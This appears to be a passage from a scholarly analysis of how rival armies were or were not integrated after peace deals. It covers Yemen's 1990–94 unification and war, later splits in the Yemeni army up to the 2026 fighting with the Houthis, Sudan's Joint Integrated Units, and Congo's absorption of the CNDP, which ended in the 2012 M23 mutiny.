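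MERIP concludes that, in retrospect, neither camp really intended to give up its forces. The scholars Michael Hudson and Fred Halliday go further and describe the united Yemen of these years as two rival states under one name. Ismail, in *Unification in Yemen*, objects that their argument is circular, because they infer from the 1994 war that the union had never been real, and give a very ambitious project only four years to succeed. This is a fair warning against treating the war as inevitable, but some evidence about the armies doesn't depend on hindsight. The northern command refused the first merger plan in mid-1990, before the election weakened the YSP and before the wave of political killings that began in 1992. Whitaker doesn't think that uniting first and integrating later was a mistake in itself, but says it could have worked only if the parties had found a way to complete the integration.

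### How the 1993 election raised the value of the southern army

Yemen held its first parliamentary election in April 1993, five months late. The constitution required constituencies to be equal in size, give or take 5 percent, so only 66 of the 301 were in the south. The YSP won 56 seats, but more than 40 of them were in the south. Islah, a new northern party of Islamists and tribal leaders with close links to Salih, won more seats than the YSP and joined the governing coalition.

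The table compares the YSP's formal share of power before and after the vote.

| | Transitional period | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in parliament | 111 of 301 (37%) | 56 of 301 (19%) |
| Cabinet posts | 17 of 34 (50%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |
| Presidential Council | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The southern army had not shrunk in the same way. Whitaker counts about 36,000 northern and 24,000 southern soldiers in the two land forces on the eve of the 1994 war, so the YSP held 19 percent of the seats but controlled 40 percent of the troops. Its two seats on the Presidential Council also owed little to electoral support. Salih and Islah let it keep them only after months of brinkmanship that ended hours before parliament voted in October.

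The YSP now had to choose between merging with the GPC, going into opposition and joining the coalition. A merger would have guaranteed some of its leaders a comfortable future. It would also have permanently ended the party's control of the southern army and left its members dependent on Salih's goodwill, a commitment problem that the YSP's leaders could hardly overlook. Al-Baid had started the merger talks, but in the agreement they signed on 10 May 1993, he and Salih promised only closer coordination "leading to a unified political organ".

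Jarallah Umar wanted the Yemeni Socialist Party (YSP) to go into opposition and rebuild its support. Whitaker thinks events might have gone better if it had, but suggests that the army was perhaps the decisive reason against leaving the government, because a party in opposition would have had no legitimate claim to command troops. So the YSP stayed in the coalition partly to keep its army, which was also becoming its best argument for a large share of power there.

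The YSP also sought institutions in which population would count for less. The May agreement proposed elected local governments and an upper house with the same number of elected members from each province. Whitaker estimated that the party could have expected about 43 percent of the upper house seats. Salih's party feared that such reforms would let the south secede by stages, and the two sides never carried them out.

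### Assassinations and al-Baid's withdrawal

From 1992, a series of bombings and shootings made southern politicians afraid to work in Sana'a. In June of that year, men in uniform shot dead Colonel Majid Murshid Said, a member of the YSP's central committee and an adviser to the defence minister. The party said it had lost 150 members in the first four years of the union. MERIP reports that over 100 party cadres were assassinated and that unknown assailants attacked 150 socialists, allies and relatives.

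YSP leaders suspected that people close to the president were responsible for the killings of party members, but Whitaker finds little firm evidence of this apart from the colonel's case and one other. Bombers also struck the homes of GPC politicians and of Salih's brother, who worked at Central Security. Other suspects included Islamist veterans of the war in Afghanistan and southern exiles with grievances from the 1986 civil war inside the YSP. MERIP reports no consensus on who was responsible. Because the YSP could not tell whether its partner was killing its members, it had a strong reason to keep its own soldiers.

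In 1992, Al-Baid stayed away from the capital for almost three months. His conditions for returning included moving the military camps out of the cities and speeding up the merger of the armed forces "at any price". He returned in November although neither condition had been met. In August 1993 he travelled to the United States and met Vice-President Al Gore without Salih's approval. On 19 August he flew home to Aden instead of Sana'a and refused to resume his duties in the capital.

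From Aden, Ali Salim al-Beidh issued eighteen demands. The second, as listed in al-bab's *Yemen Socialist Party* (1993), was to remove the military camps from the main cities "within a fixed time limit", which the statement of May 1990 had not set. In October he stayed away from the new Presidential Council's swearing-in. On 29 October, when a compromise seemed close, attackers struck his sons and nephew, and MERIP writes that this ended the deal. Other YSP ministers, members of parliament and officials followed him south. The cabinet stopped meeting, and government departments in the north and south stopped communicating with each other.

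### The Amman accord

Two respected northern figures, Mujahid abu Shawarib and Sinan abu Luhum, then brought together a committee of 30 people from the ruling parties, the opposition and public life. It met almost continuously from 23 November 1993 and on 18 January 1994 issued the Document of Pledge and Accord, a plan for reforming almost the whole state. Its military clauses were much more specific than anything from 1990. According to the translation in al-bab's *The Document of Pledge and Accord* (1994), which comes with a warning about inaccuracies, they required the following:

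- All forces would leave the cities within two months, as a step towards merging and reorganising the armies within four.
- Units in seven provinces along the old border would move elsewhere, under a decision due within a week.
- Troop movements, recruitment and the arming of new units would stop.
- The government would cancel all illegal promotions made since the start of 1993.
- Officers in senior commands would serve for no more than five years, and soldiers could not belong to parties.

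The aim was an army "void of any sectarian, regional, familial or tribal influence". This covered both sides' complaints, one about the YSP's officers and the other about Salih's relatives.

Whitaker considers the section on reorganising the armed forces perhaps the weakest part of the document, because it repeated familiar aims without a mechanism for merging the forces. The clauses set deadlines but did not specify who would command the merged units. The defence ministry was to draft the plan for leaving the cities, the cabinet to approve it and the Presidential Council to ratify it. Socialists headed the ministry and the cabinet, and Salih chaired the council, so either side could delay the plan without renouncing the accord. The order of withdrawals was also sensitive. The border clause covered the provinces where the two northern brigades in the south were based, but not those of the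 southern brigades at Amran and Dhamar, so the north could have lost its position in Abyan while southern troops were still close to Sana'a.

Neither leadership was eager to carry out the accord. It accepted most of the YSP's demands, but implementing it would have required the party's leaders to return to Sana'a, where they feared for their lives and would have lost the leverage their absence gave them. Salih wanted to reject the document until his advisers persuaded him that accepting it was the better tactic. It was in the GPC's interest to implement enough of it to bring the YSP back, and the GPC could decide about the rest later. The *Yemen Times (1994)* reflected the public's doubts a week before the signing, when a commentator asked "what good is that?" while neither side would budge.

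Al-Baid asked for "real and adequate guarantees" that Salih would carry out the terms. The YSP wanted representatives of the United States, the European Union, Russia, China and several Arab states at the ceremony, and the GPC accused it of trying to internationalise the dispute. King Hussein of Jordan finally offered to host the signing in Amman on 20 February 1994. Al-Baid arrived late and shook Salih's hand only after the king coaxed him. He was on a plane to Saudi Arabia little more than an hour after his speech.

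That evening northern soldiers of the Amaliqa Brigade stopped a southern colonel at a checkpoint in Abyan, and he took refuge with a southern brigade nearby. The clash that followed killed between four and ten soldiers. A committee with American and French military attachés and officials from Jordan and Oman had been monitoring troop movements since November, but it could not persuade the southern reinforcements to go back to their base. On 27 February the *Yemen Times* reported that Jordan and Oman had sent troops to stand between the two armies, and that one of Islah's leaders, Abd al-Majid al-Zindani, was touring northern camps and stirring up the soldiers against the YSP.

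## How Yemen's two armies went to war in 1994

On the eve of the war the north had 36,000 soldiers and about 800 tanks, and the south had 24,000 soldiers and 530 tanks, giving the north a three-to-two advantage in both. The south had more combat aircraft, 114 to the north's 83, although the north may have had another 40 or so in storage. Whitaker, who gives these figures, adds that some of the equipment may not have worked. A month before the war, the *Yemen Times* published an estimate that the north had a three-to-one advantage, which would shrink if the war dragged on because the south was rearming.

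The southern leaders had a good chance of setting up a separate state if they could hold out until a stalemate or a ceasefire. Salih, however, had to conquer the south to claim any kind of victory, and nobody had ever conquered the whole of Yemen. But about a third of the southern army was in the north, so the south was less safe than the numbers alone made it look.

### Where the exchanged brigades were

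The table shows where the eight exchanged garrisons were and what became of them.

| Force | Position | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Third Armoured Brigade | Amran, 38 miles north of Sana'a | Northern troops destroyed it between 27 April and 2 May |
| Southern Basahib Brigade | Dhamar, 60 miles south of Sana'a | Northern troops destroyed or dispersed it in early May |
| Southern First Artillery Brigade | Yarim, a few miles beyond Dhamar | Northern troops surrounded it after Amran, then attacked |
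| Southern Fourth Infantry Brigade | Kawlan | Northern troops attacked it in May |
| Southern Fifth Infantry Brigade | Harf Sufyan | Northern troops attacked it in May |
| Northern Amaliqa Brigade | Lawdar, in Abyan | Southern troops blocked its supply road in April |
| Northern Second Armoured Brigade | al-Raha, in Lahij | Southern troops shadowed it before the war |
| Northern Central Security force | Near Aden airport | Aden's authorities cut off its water and power |

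The positions are Whitaker's, and other sources differ on the southern units. *Human Rights in Yemen During and After the 1994 War* (Human Rights Watch, 1994) also lists five, but puts one at Arqub instead of Kawlan. *Yemen's rival armies turn on each other* (Black and Whitaker, 1994), a *Guardian* article, lists only three, at Dhamar, Amran and Sa'ada. Five is the better figure, because Black and Whitaker wrote in the first days of the war, when reporters had little hard information, and Whitaker gave the longer list in his later book. "Sa'ada" may refer to the brigade at Harf Sufyan, which is on the road to that city.

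The exchange was also unequal. The south had put more than a third of its roughly 14 brigades within the north's reach, while the north had risked two of its at least 24 brigades, plus about 1,500 Central Security paramilitaries. Whitaker concludes that the southern leaders stood to lose a third of their army in the opening stages of a war. If that meant a third of their soldiers, the north's advantage in troops would grow from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1 before the main fight for the south began.

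### How the garrisons became targets

An exchanged garrison reassures its hosts because a government planning to attack would be unlikely to leave a brigade where the other side could destroy it. But the brigade is also an armed force close to the hosts' main cities. As the political crisis deepened, commanders on both sides worried more about this threat and were less reassured by the garrisons' vulnerability.

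Each side first posted troops around the units the other had stationed in its territory. According to Whitaker, opposing forces shadowed all eight of these garrisons for weeks before the war and almost surrounded some. Troops in such positions control the roads, and an armoured brigade cannot last long without fuel, food and ammunition. By the third week of April, the north was supplying the Amaliqa Brigade by helicopter because southern forces had closed the road. The Central Security camp in Aden came under similar pressure when its water and power were cut, which Human Rights Watch dates to early 1994.

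Black and Whitaker report that the Socialists tried to recall the southern brigades early in 1994 and that the north refused. The north probably refused because the returning troops would have strengthened an army that might soon be defending a separate state. To the southern leaders, the refusal made hostages of a large part of their army. The soldiers were nervous too, and on the night of 6 April the Basahib Brigade at Dhamar fired wildly.

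By then the garrisons gave each side a reason to attack first. If the south waited for a northern attack, it would lose the brigades it could use to threaten Sana'a. Northern commanders could destroy those brigades fairly easily while they were isolated, but if they waited they risked an assault on the capital. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to cause wars by themselves, but the exchange of garrisons made them unusually large in Yemen, especially for the north.

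### The battle of Amran

At Amran, in the north, the southern Third Armoured Brigade shared a camp with the northern First Armoured Brigade. On 27 April 1994, the first anniversary of the election, the two brigades began fighting. They fought at close quarters for three days, with about 200 tanks between them. Estimates of the dead and wounded range from 180 to 400, and the southern brigade lost about 60 tanks. By 2 May it had been destroyed, and its survivors had fled to nearby villages or been captured. Whitaker writes that the northern troops had wiped out a brigade twice their size.

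Each side said that the other had fired first. In the northern account, a discharged officer named Yahya Dahesh led ten vehicles in an attack on the northern barracks while the soldiers were having lunch. The YSP said that northern forces commanded by Ali Muhsin al-Ahmar, a kinsman of Salih, had attacked its troops without provocation. Officers from the multinational monitoring committee also came under fire and fled. Whitaker does not settle who fired first, but thinks that the north had the advantage of surprise.

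The battle also ended most of the south's hopes of help from the northern tribes. Southern leaders had felt fairly secure at Amran because it lay in Bakil territory. During the fighting, the YSP claimed that tribesmen had destroyed 13 northern tanks. After the defeat, there were no more reports of northern tribes fighting for the south. According to Whitaker, the tribes saw how badly the south had lost and decided to stay out.

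### From the air raids to the fall of Aden

Northern forces then surrounded the southern brigades at Yarim and Dhamar. The northern forces included units of the Republican Guard, an elite force separate from the ordinary army that had helped keep Salih in power. Some claimed that the southerners at Dhamar were about to march on Sana'a. On the night of 4 May southern aircraft bombed the airports at Sana'a, Ta'izz and Hudaydah, the presidential palace, the country's two main power stations, Hudaydah's port and the oil facilities at Ma'rib. The southern commanders seem to have wanted to disrupt the power supply and delay retaliation by the northern air force, which had to wait for daylight. Northern troops attacked the southern units still in the north. The battle with the Basahib Brigade severely damaged the market town of Dhamar.

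Accounts differ on what turned the fighting into full-scale war. Whitaker dates it from the air raids, but Human Rights Watch says that renewed fighting at Dhamar on 4 May set it off. Black and Whitaker give the second account some support, suggesting that the south may have timed its raids for when the Republican Guard had left the capital to fight at Dhamar. If so, the raids were partly a response to the destruction of the garrisons.

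Salih declared a state of emergency, and a special session of parliament dismissed al-Baid as vice-president. The northern army then followed a plan that, according to Whitaker, its leaders had prepared with some care well before the war. The plan was to eliminate the southern forces in the north, then drive through Abyan to the sea to separate Aden from Hadramaut, and finally besiege Aden until it surrendered. The main battles took place in Abyan and around the al-Anad base, which controlled the junction of the two paved roads to Aden from the north.

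On 21 May sixteen Socialists and others declared a separate state in the south, the Yemeni Democratic Republic. They were already on the defensive. Saudi Arabia, which probably paid for many of the south's new weapons, unsuccessfully urged other governments to recognise the new state. Northern forces ignored two UN Security Council resolutions and kept advancing. Human Rights Watch found that they killed and injured hundreds of civilians by shelling Aden indiscriminately. On 28 June they deliberately damaged a pumping station, leaving the city with almost no water for weeks. Southern forces fired Scud rockets at northern cities.

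The last southern leaders left Aden late on 6 July. Their troops dispersed, and the city fell the next day without the house-to-house fighting that people had feared. Within days the leaders also abandoned Mukalla, the main port of Hadramaut, and 10,000 to 15,000 other Yemenis followed them abroad.

### Why the experts were wrong

In the first days of the war, foreign diplomats and military analysts mostly agreed that neither side was likely to win, and that if one did, it would be the south. Robert Pelletreau, an American assistant secretary of state, said on 10 May that there was no military solution. Whitaker thinks Pelletreau was partly arguing for a ceasefire, since he had come to Yemen on a peace mission.

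Others based their predictions on the border wars of 1972 and 1979, which had both ended inconclusively. Unlike in those wars, the south began the 1994 war with a third of its army behind northern lines. Prejudice also influenced predictions. Western diplomats found southern officials well organised and easy to deal with, and told stories about northern incompetence. One unnamed expert told Reuters that the north could not win, and described how it had lost four Saudi helicopters within a week in the 1970s.

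The south's defeat had other causes besides the loss of the garrisons. Parts of the northern army had fought for Iraq against Iran in the 1980s and learned tactics the southerners had never faced. The south could not use some of its new weapons because it lacked trained crews. Its air force hit several important targets but did not affect the course of the war.

After the 1986 civil war inside the YSP, the southern army recruited mainly from three areas, so it did not represent the whole south. Seven brigades from Abyan and Shabwa that had fled north that year fought for Salih in 1994, so the defenders of Shabwa faced returning southerners. The north won every major land battle, including those fought in the south, and might well have won the war without its early victories at Amran and Dhamar. But it would probably have needed more time, which the south could have used to finish rearming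 and press for a ceasefire.

### Who was responsible for the war

Whitaker believes that the north struck pre-emptively, before the YSP was ready. The northern campaign plan supports this, since its first step was to remove the southern garrisons. Salih's security forces had also found hidden weapons in Sana'a after hearing of unusually bulky deliveries to hairdressers and other small businesses. Salih ordered them to leave the weapons in place until just before the war, when they seized them.

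The north also had a reason to hurry. A northern leader said after the war that the south's preparations had been up to six months from completion, and large quantities of weapons, including modern MiG-29 aircraft, were on their way to Aden. If the military balance was shifting against the north, Salih had more to gain from breaking the unity agreement in the spring of 1994 than from waiting. The leader had an interest in making an attack look necessary, but the late arrival of the weapons is consistent with the claim.

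There is also good evidence that the YSP escalated on purpose. According to Whitaker, its leaders steadily escalated the dispute over the year before the war, knowing that this might lead to fighting and to some extent inviting it. They asked northern tribal leaders for support and bribed some of them. One southern leader, Salim Salih Muhammad, later complained that expected help in the north had not come. Northern security sources described a plan for an uprising in central Sana'a, during which the southern units at Amran and Dhamar would converge on the capital.

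This last claim comes from the winning side, and the YSP did not seem to have a settled plan in May. It could not say whether it was fighting to overthrow Salih or to leave the union. Support for secession within the party came mainly from a small group of leaders from Hadramaut, and few people in the south wanted a separate state. The leaders may have meant to try the uprising first and secede if it failed.

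Mutual fear could have started the battle of Amran without either side planning it. Two armoured brigades in one camp, each expecting an attack, might have begun shooting over a quarrel. Even a modest chance that the plan for an uprising was real would also have been enough for northern commanders to justify attacking brigades they had already surrounded.

But fear explains only the start of the war. Sana'a was much safer once the southern brigades had gone, yet Salih's army fought on for two months until it held Aden. Human Rights Watch concluded that the southern forces had done much to provoke the war, and that Salih's army attacked to unify the country by force under his leadership. This seems fairer than blaming one side. The garrisons explain where and when the war began, and why it went so badly for the south, better than they explain why both leaderships were willing to fight.

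### One army by dismissal

Salih then disbanded the southern army, confiscated its weapons and infrastructure, and forced most of its officers and soldiers to retire early, according to Al-Shargabi's *The Restructuring of the Yemeni Army*. This gave Yemen a single official army without merging the two old ones.

In 2007 the dismissed men founded an association of military retirees and helped to establish the Southern Movement, which at first campaigned peacefully for their rights. By 2009 some of its factions were demanding secession. Salih had removed the southern army as a military threat, but the way he did it helped to revive the secessionist cause its leaders had fought for.

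In September 2013, Salih's successor, Abd Rabbuh Mansur Hadi, tried to repair some of the damage by reinstating about 800 people who had been retired after the war, according to AFP's *Yemen's Hadi reinstates officers in south* (2013). Almost 600 were army officers, and the rest were from the interior ministry and the police. Southerners were asking for compensation for around 70,000 soldiers and officials. The southern army, navy and air force together had fewer than 30,000 members in 1994, so most of the 70,000 were presumably civilians or police. Even so, nineteen years after the war, Hadi's decrees reached only a small fraction of the people with a grievance.

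### How the northern army split

The victorious army was not united either. Officers from Salih's Sanhan tribe, which makes up about 1 percent of the population, held 70 percent of the commanding posts in the military and security services. They had supported Salih since 1978, and he had an unwritten agreement with them that Ali Muhsin al-Ahmar would succeed him if he died. In 1999, however, Salih began to prepare his son Ahmad for the presidency. He gave Ahmad command of the Republican Guard and expanded it to more than thirty brigades.

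Since the union, the YSP had wanted to place the Guard under the defence minister, while Salih's party had wanted to keep it directly under the president. With the YSP defeated, nobody could stop Salih from using it as a private army. Meanwhile, he tried to wear down the units of Ali Muhsin, whose troops had won at Amran, by sending them into six wars between 2004 and 2010 against the Houthis, an armed movement from the far north formally called Ansar Allah. Al-Shargabi also cites a leaked American cable alleging that in 2009 Salih gave the Saudi air force the location of Ali Muhsin's command post and described it as a Houthi hideout.

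The division became open during the 2011 uprising. On 21 March Ali Muhsin and other senior officers declared their support for the protesters, and the two halves of the army later fought each other in Sana'a and other cities. A settlement sponsored by the Gulf monarchies provided for a committee to end the split, and Hadi began to remove Salih's allies from their commands in 2012. He had little time before the Houthis seized Sana'a in 2014. In 2015 a Saudi-led coalition went to war to restore his government.

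### The forces against the Houthis in 2026

The government's side in that war again consisted of separate armies. ABC News' *Yemen’s factions battling Iran-backed Houthis share a common enemy* (2026) describes several of them:

- The National Resistance Forces, with an estimated 30,000 fighters, are mostly northerners under a relative of Salih.
- The Giants Brigades are mostly southern tribesmen who follow Salafism, a strict form of Sunni Islam, and remember Salih's rule with bitterness. They are not the northern brigade of the same name that was in Abyan in 1994.
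- The National Shield, which Saudi Arabia helped to set up in 2023 as an umbrella force, reports to Rashad al-Alimi, who chairs the government's Presidential Leadership Council.

The Southern Transitional Council, a separatist group, has substantial forces of its own.

For years the United Arab Emirates funded some of these factions and Saudi Arabia funded others. Emirati-backed separatists stepped up their clashes with rival factions in 2025, and Saudi Arabia bombed what it suspected was an Emirati arms shipment. In January 2026 the Emirates announced their withdrawal from the war. Saudi Arabia, now the only patron, tried to bring all the factions under its command and payroll, but some commanders were reluctant to give up their autonomy and sources of revenue.

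Al-Alimi declared on 12 August that Yemen's armed forces now answered to a single operations room (Sputnik Arabic, *رئيس مجلس القيادة اليمني*, 2026). The Houthis captured the port of Mokha on 10 September and an island in the Bab el-Mandeb strait a day later. Ghobari, Azhari and Abouhassira (2026), in *Yemeni government launches offensive to seize all areas from Iran-backed Houthis*, put the total loss at about 150 kilometres of coast. Officials told ABC News that leadership disputes and poor coordination between the factions were a major factor in the defeat.

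The government announced a counter-offensive in early October. Two weeks later, a source in the Giants Brigades told Xinhua that it had made "little headway" (*Yemen gov't offensive makes little headway amid continued fighting*, 2026). The source blamed entrenched Houthi defences, missiles and drones, the Emirati withdrawal and difficulty coordinating the allied forces. In mid-November the Houthis took the Kharaz base, which protected the western approach to Aden. Xinhua's *Houthis advance toward Yemen's Aden as gov't forces suffer fresh setbacks* (2026) reported that the Southern Transitional Council had largely stayed out of the fighting. A military source told the agency that tensions between the council and Saudi Arabia were one cause of the government's setbacks.

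By the definition used here, these forces were still far from integrated. They shared a government and a paymaster, but most fought as whole units under their own leaders. The commander of the Giants Brigades, Abdulrahman al-Mahrami, had a seat on the council that was supposed to be in charge of him (al-Ward, *Yemen's Salafist Commanders Are Shaping Its Battlefield*, 2026). The Yemen analyst Mohammed al-Basha told Reuters that the factions shared an enemy but not their objectives, territorial priorities or "willingness to fight" (*In Yemen's Aden, divided government forces prepare for a Houthi assault*, 2026).

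This division's contribution to the defeats is harder to judge. Many of the people who blame poor coordination are anonymous officers with rivals to discredit, and the government lost Emirati support in the same year. A unified army might also have lost ground to the Houthis' missiles and drones. But the southern separatists could stay out of the campaign only because they were not under the government's command.

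By 24 November the Houthis were within 60 kilometres of Aden, according to *Houthis won't seize Aden, Yemeni government forces say* (Stewart and Azhari, 2026). An army spokesman admitted that the situation was "not where we want it to be" but insisted that the city would hold. On 4 December, *High on victories, Houthis have Aden in their crosshairs* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026) still left open whether the Houthis would try to take Aden or only keep it under threat.

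## Joint units, whole blocs or individual recruits

Yemen's leaders left both armies whole, but most partial mergers combine at least some of the soldiers, through joint units, bloc integration or individual integration. The best test of these designs is whose orders the soldiers would obey in a crisis. Sudan tried joint units in 2005, and Congo took in a rebel movement almost whole in 2009. In Syria, the government and a Kurdish-led force spent most of 2025 arguing over whether the force's fighters should join the army as a bloc or individually, and went to war in January 2026 before settling the question.

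### Sudan's joint units

Sudan's peace agreement of January 2005 ended a civil war that had begun in 1983 and promised the south a referendum on independence in 2011. In the meantime, the northern army and the SPLA would withdraw to their own sides of the internal border. Joint Integrated Units, with equal numbers from both armies, would take over in the main southern towns, around the oilfields and in the disputed border areas. If southerners voted for unity, these units would become the foundation of a national army.

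The units also gave each side a lawful way to keep soldiers on the other's territory, much as the exchanged brigades had in Yemen. According to Small Arms Survey's *Neither 'joint' nor 'integrated'* (2008), Khartoum wanted to stay close to the southern oilfields. The SPLA wanted to keep a presence in Abyei, Blue Nile and the Nuba Mountains, where many people had fought on its side and felt it had abandoned them.

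Formally, the units had a single command. They answered to a Joint Defence Board made up of the two chiefs of staff, their deputies and other senior officers. The board's chair rotated between the armies, as did the posts of commander and deputy commander. The presidency funded the units directly, bypassing both armies, to prevent irregular pay and accusations of favouritism, and soldiers from both sides were entitled to the same wage. But the SPLA paid its regular troops more than the northern army paid its own, so it often gave its men in the joint units an extra allowance, sometimes in food or supplies. The northern soldiers resented this, and it left the southern soldiers partly dependent on their old army.

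The plan called for 39,600 troops, 600 more than the peace agreement had authorised, because the UN mission counted an additional contingent for Abyei. The first deadline was 9 October 2006. After the SPLA's political wing walked out of the national government in protest at the slow progress, the parties moved the deadline to 9 January 2008. By 11 March 2008 UN monitors had verified 33,698 soldiers, or 85 percent of the target. The northern army had supplied about 90 percent of its share and the SPLA 82 percent. Only the brigade in Khartoum was at full strength.

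The lack of contact between the two contingents mattered more than the shortage of soldiers. At first they lived completely apart. In Malakal, the capital of Upper Nile state, they had barracks on opposite sides of the city, and only their top officers met, and then only occasionally. Each army insisted on its own training programme, and the joint training due by October 2006 had still not taken place in March 2008. A monitoring commission of Sudanese and international officials reported in 2007 that the two commands had separate administrations and little professional contact. Small Arms Survey described the joint units as "little more than co-located units" of the two armies.

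The armies made some progress. They agreed on a basic joint doctrine, and their contingents began to share bases in Wau and Juba in 2006 and later in Malakal, where mixed patrols drove around the town. After training together in demining, 140 soldiers from both sides helped to clear a railway line. But none of this work set one parent army against the other, so the soldiers could do it well without having to choose between two sets of orders.

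### Malakal and Abyei

In November 2006 fighting broke out in Malakal, and members of the joint unit there turned on each other. The northern half of the unit included militiamen under Gabriel Tang-Ginya, a commander in the South Sudan Defense Forces, which had fought for Khartoum during the war. The rules required each army to absorb its allied militias fully before sending any of their men to a joint unit. The SPLA complained that Khartoum had skipped this step, and each side accused the other of using the units as a dumping ground for militias.

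Tang-Ginya later told Small Arms Survey that his men had been afraid the northern army would move them north, and that he had put them in the joint unit so they could stay. A year after the fighting, he said he still commanded the men who had officially joined the northern army and then the joint unit. If so, they were following him rather than either of their two official chains of command. Jan Pronk, the UN envoy at the time, said the joint units tended to become "a splitting force".

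The fighting in Malakal shows only that a joint unit could not hold together when the forces behind it fought. It doesn't prove that the unit made the town more violent, because both sides already had armed men there and might have fought without it. There was also a local ethnic conflict, since most of the SPLA contingent were Dinka and Small Arms Survey describes Malakal as a Nuer town. In Yambio, in the far south-west, Dinka soldiers from a joint unit detained Azande policemen and later killed two of them. This was more a failure of discipline than a clash between two armies.

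In Abyei, on the disputed north-south border, the parent armies fought around a joint unit. By March 2008 the battalion there had 594 of its planned 600 soldiers, but major clashes between the SPLA, the northern army and Misseriya herders allied with Khartoum had been going on in the area since December. The battalion would have been too small to separate the two armies even if its halves had trusted each other.

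Delays in forming the joint units also slowed the rest of the peace agreement. Khartoum had to withdraw its other troops from the south by 9 July 2007, whether or not the units were ready. The SPLA had to leave the north only once the units were in place, so it could legally stay until they were complete, and it controlled half of the recruits needed to complete them. By 9 January 2008 UN monitors had verified the withdrawal of 92 percent of northern troops from the south, but only 12 percent of SPLA troops from the north. The SPLA's larger shortfall in the joint units is consistent with deliberate delay, though poor logistics could also explain it. Khartoum had also missed its own deadline, and both sides used the slow formation of the units to excuse other violations.

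Southerners voted for independence in January 2011, which left the joint units without a purpose. The northern army then ordered its men in the Malakal unit to go north, where it would disarm them and discharge them with compensation. Small Arms Survey's *Former SAF Joint Integrated Unit displays its weapons* (2011) reports that 784 of them defected to the SPLA on 19 February under their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Peter Wol. They took weapons that the northern army had reportedly supplied. The defection is weak evidence that integration worked. After years in a unit that was half SPLA, the men still left as a body under their own officer, probably because they would rather be soldiers in the south than unemployed in the north.

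### How Congo absorbed the CNDP

After its 2002 peace deal, Congo tried to break up the old factions. In a process called *brassage*, the army mixed soldiers from different sides into new brigades and could send them anywhere in the country. In North Kivu, on the Rwandan border, many soldiers from the former rebel brigades refused to go. They rallied around Laurent Nkunda, a dissident Tutsi general, who founded the CNDP in July 2006.

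Stearns (2012), in *From CNDP to M23*, bases his account of the movement largely on interviews with its officers. He thinks the rebellion's main cause was a belief, shared by Rwanda's government and by Tutsi businessmen and commanders in North Kivu, that the Congolese state could not protect their security, investments and political power. The Tutsi community included some of the province's richest landowners, but it also faced intense hostility, and a militia that included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda was still active nearby. If these officers were sent a thousand miles away, they would have to rely on a state they did not trust to protect their families, land and businesses.

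In late 2006 the CNDP advanced on the provincial capital, Goma, and UN peacekeepers killed at least 150 of its soldiers. The two sides then agreed on a compromise called *mixage*, under which CNDP troops would join six "mixed" brigades without having to leave the region. Nkunda kept his units intact up to battalion level and his general staff untouched. He claimed to have 7,221 soldiers, probably about 40 percent more than the real number. The government used his figure to pay the CNDP about $190,000 a month in salaries, and also supplied some ammunition. "Mixage – that's how we built the CNDP," one of his senior officers told Stearns. The arrangement collapsed within months. In December 2007 the government sent around 20,000 troops against the CNDP, but the CNDP routed them at Mushaki.

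The 2009 merger resulted from a private deal between Congo and Rwanda. The CNDP's chief of staff, Bosco Ntaganda, announced Nkunda's removal in January, and Rwanda arrested Nkunda soon afterwards. Ntaganda then took the movement into the Congolese army. Senior officers were promised important posts and guaranteed that the army would not transfer them out of the Kivus, the two provinces on Congo's eastern border.

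The CNDP exploited this merger as well. It had 5,276 soldiers but submitted a list of more than twice that number, and used the extra salaries and rations to keep recruiting. It handed over only about half as many light weapons as it had soldiers, and almost no heavy ones. Former officers admitted hiding the rest, much of it probably on Ntaganda's ranch. CNDP members received more than a quarter of the senior commands in the two provinces. Ntaganda became deputy commander of the army's operations against other armed groups, and after his superior was injured in a plane crash in 2011, he approved all major operations and appointments in the Kivus. His allies controlled several mining areas. A Congolese intelligence officer attributed the government's tolerance to a mix of appeasement, disorganisation and greed, since some people in the capital, Kinshasa, were also getting rich.

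Kinshasa had never meant the arrangement to last. A senior army officer told Stearns that the plan was to integrate the rebels, "slowly wear down their chain of command", and then send their officers elsewhere. Rwanda expected the CNDP's network to survive inside the army and protect Rwandan interests. The Rift Valley Institute, which published Stearns's study, concludes that Rwanda was right.

### The mutiny of 2012

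From September 2010 the government tried several times to transfer former CNDP commanders out of the Kivus. They refused, citing their safety, discrimination against Tutsi and the unfinished campaign against the Rwandan militia. In February 2011 the army began reorganising its eastern units into regiments of 1,200, partly to eliminate parallel commands and soldiers who existed only on paper. Ntaganda used the reform to put more of his own men in command.

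The pressure increased early in 2012. President Joseph Kabila's closest adviser went to Rwanda in February to ask for help redeploying the officers. The government invited them to a seminar in Kinshasa. Ntaganda forbade them to go, but at least five senior officers went anyway. Foreign donors wanted Kabila to hand Ntaganda over to the International Criminal Court, which had charged him with crimes in another part of Congo. In March the court convicted Thomas Lubanga, the militia leader Ntaganda had served there. One officer described the mood among the plotters: "if we wait too long, we will be too divided to act".

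This closely matches the defection window in the model. The former rebels were still strong in the spring of 2012, but they could see that transfers and private offers of money and promotion would soon break up their network. Bloc integration had let them join the army in 2009 without an immediate loss of strength, but it only postponed that loss until the government felt able to impose it.

When the mutiny began, however, most of the bloc did not follow its old leaders. Officers in North and South Kivu defected at about the same time, but most of their troops returned to the army within days. Most of the 365 mutineers in South Kivu either rejoined the army or were arrested. One former CNDP officer said the soldiers were tired of watching their commanders get rich. According to the Congo Research Group, which studies the country's armed groups, most Congolese Tutsi officers refused to join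 the mutiny, and the government sent them to the front line against the mutineers.

The mutiny survived because of decisions made in Kinshasa and Kigali. On 8 April, Congolese and Rwandan officials agreed that Ntaganda could stay on his ranch and that a commission would decide what to do with the other mutineers. The next day Kabila insisted that deserters would face military justice and that former CNDP troops would go to other parts of the country. Stearns considers this the turning point. He writes that Rwanda, which had been involved in planning the mutiny since 2011, now supported the mutineers openly to save them from defeat. In early May the mutineers moved to hills along the border, and on 6 May they announced a new movement, the M23, named after the agreement of 23 March 2009.

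By June the M23 had between 1,500 and 2,500 troops, less than half the number who had entered the army in 2009, and some were new recruits. With Rwandan help it took the town of Rutshuru in July and was about 25 kilometres from Goma by October. It claimed to be fighting because the Congolese government had broken the 2009 agreement. Stearns finds some truth in this, since few refugees had returned and the joint follow-up committee had rarely met. But the government had confirmed most of the senior officers' ranks, and complaints of unequal pay were odd from commanders who had made fortunes from smuggling.

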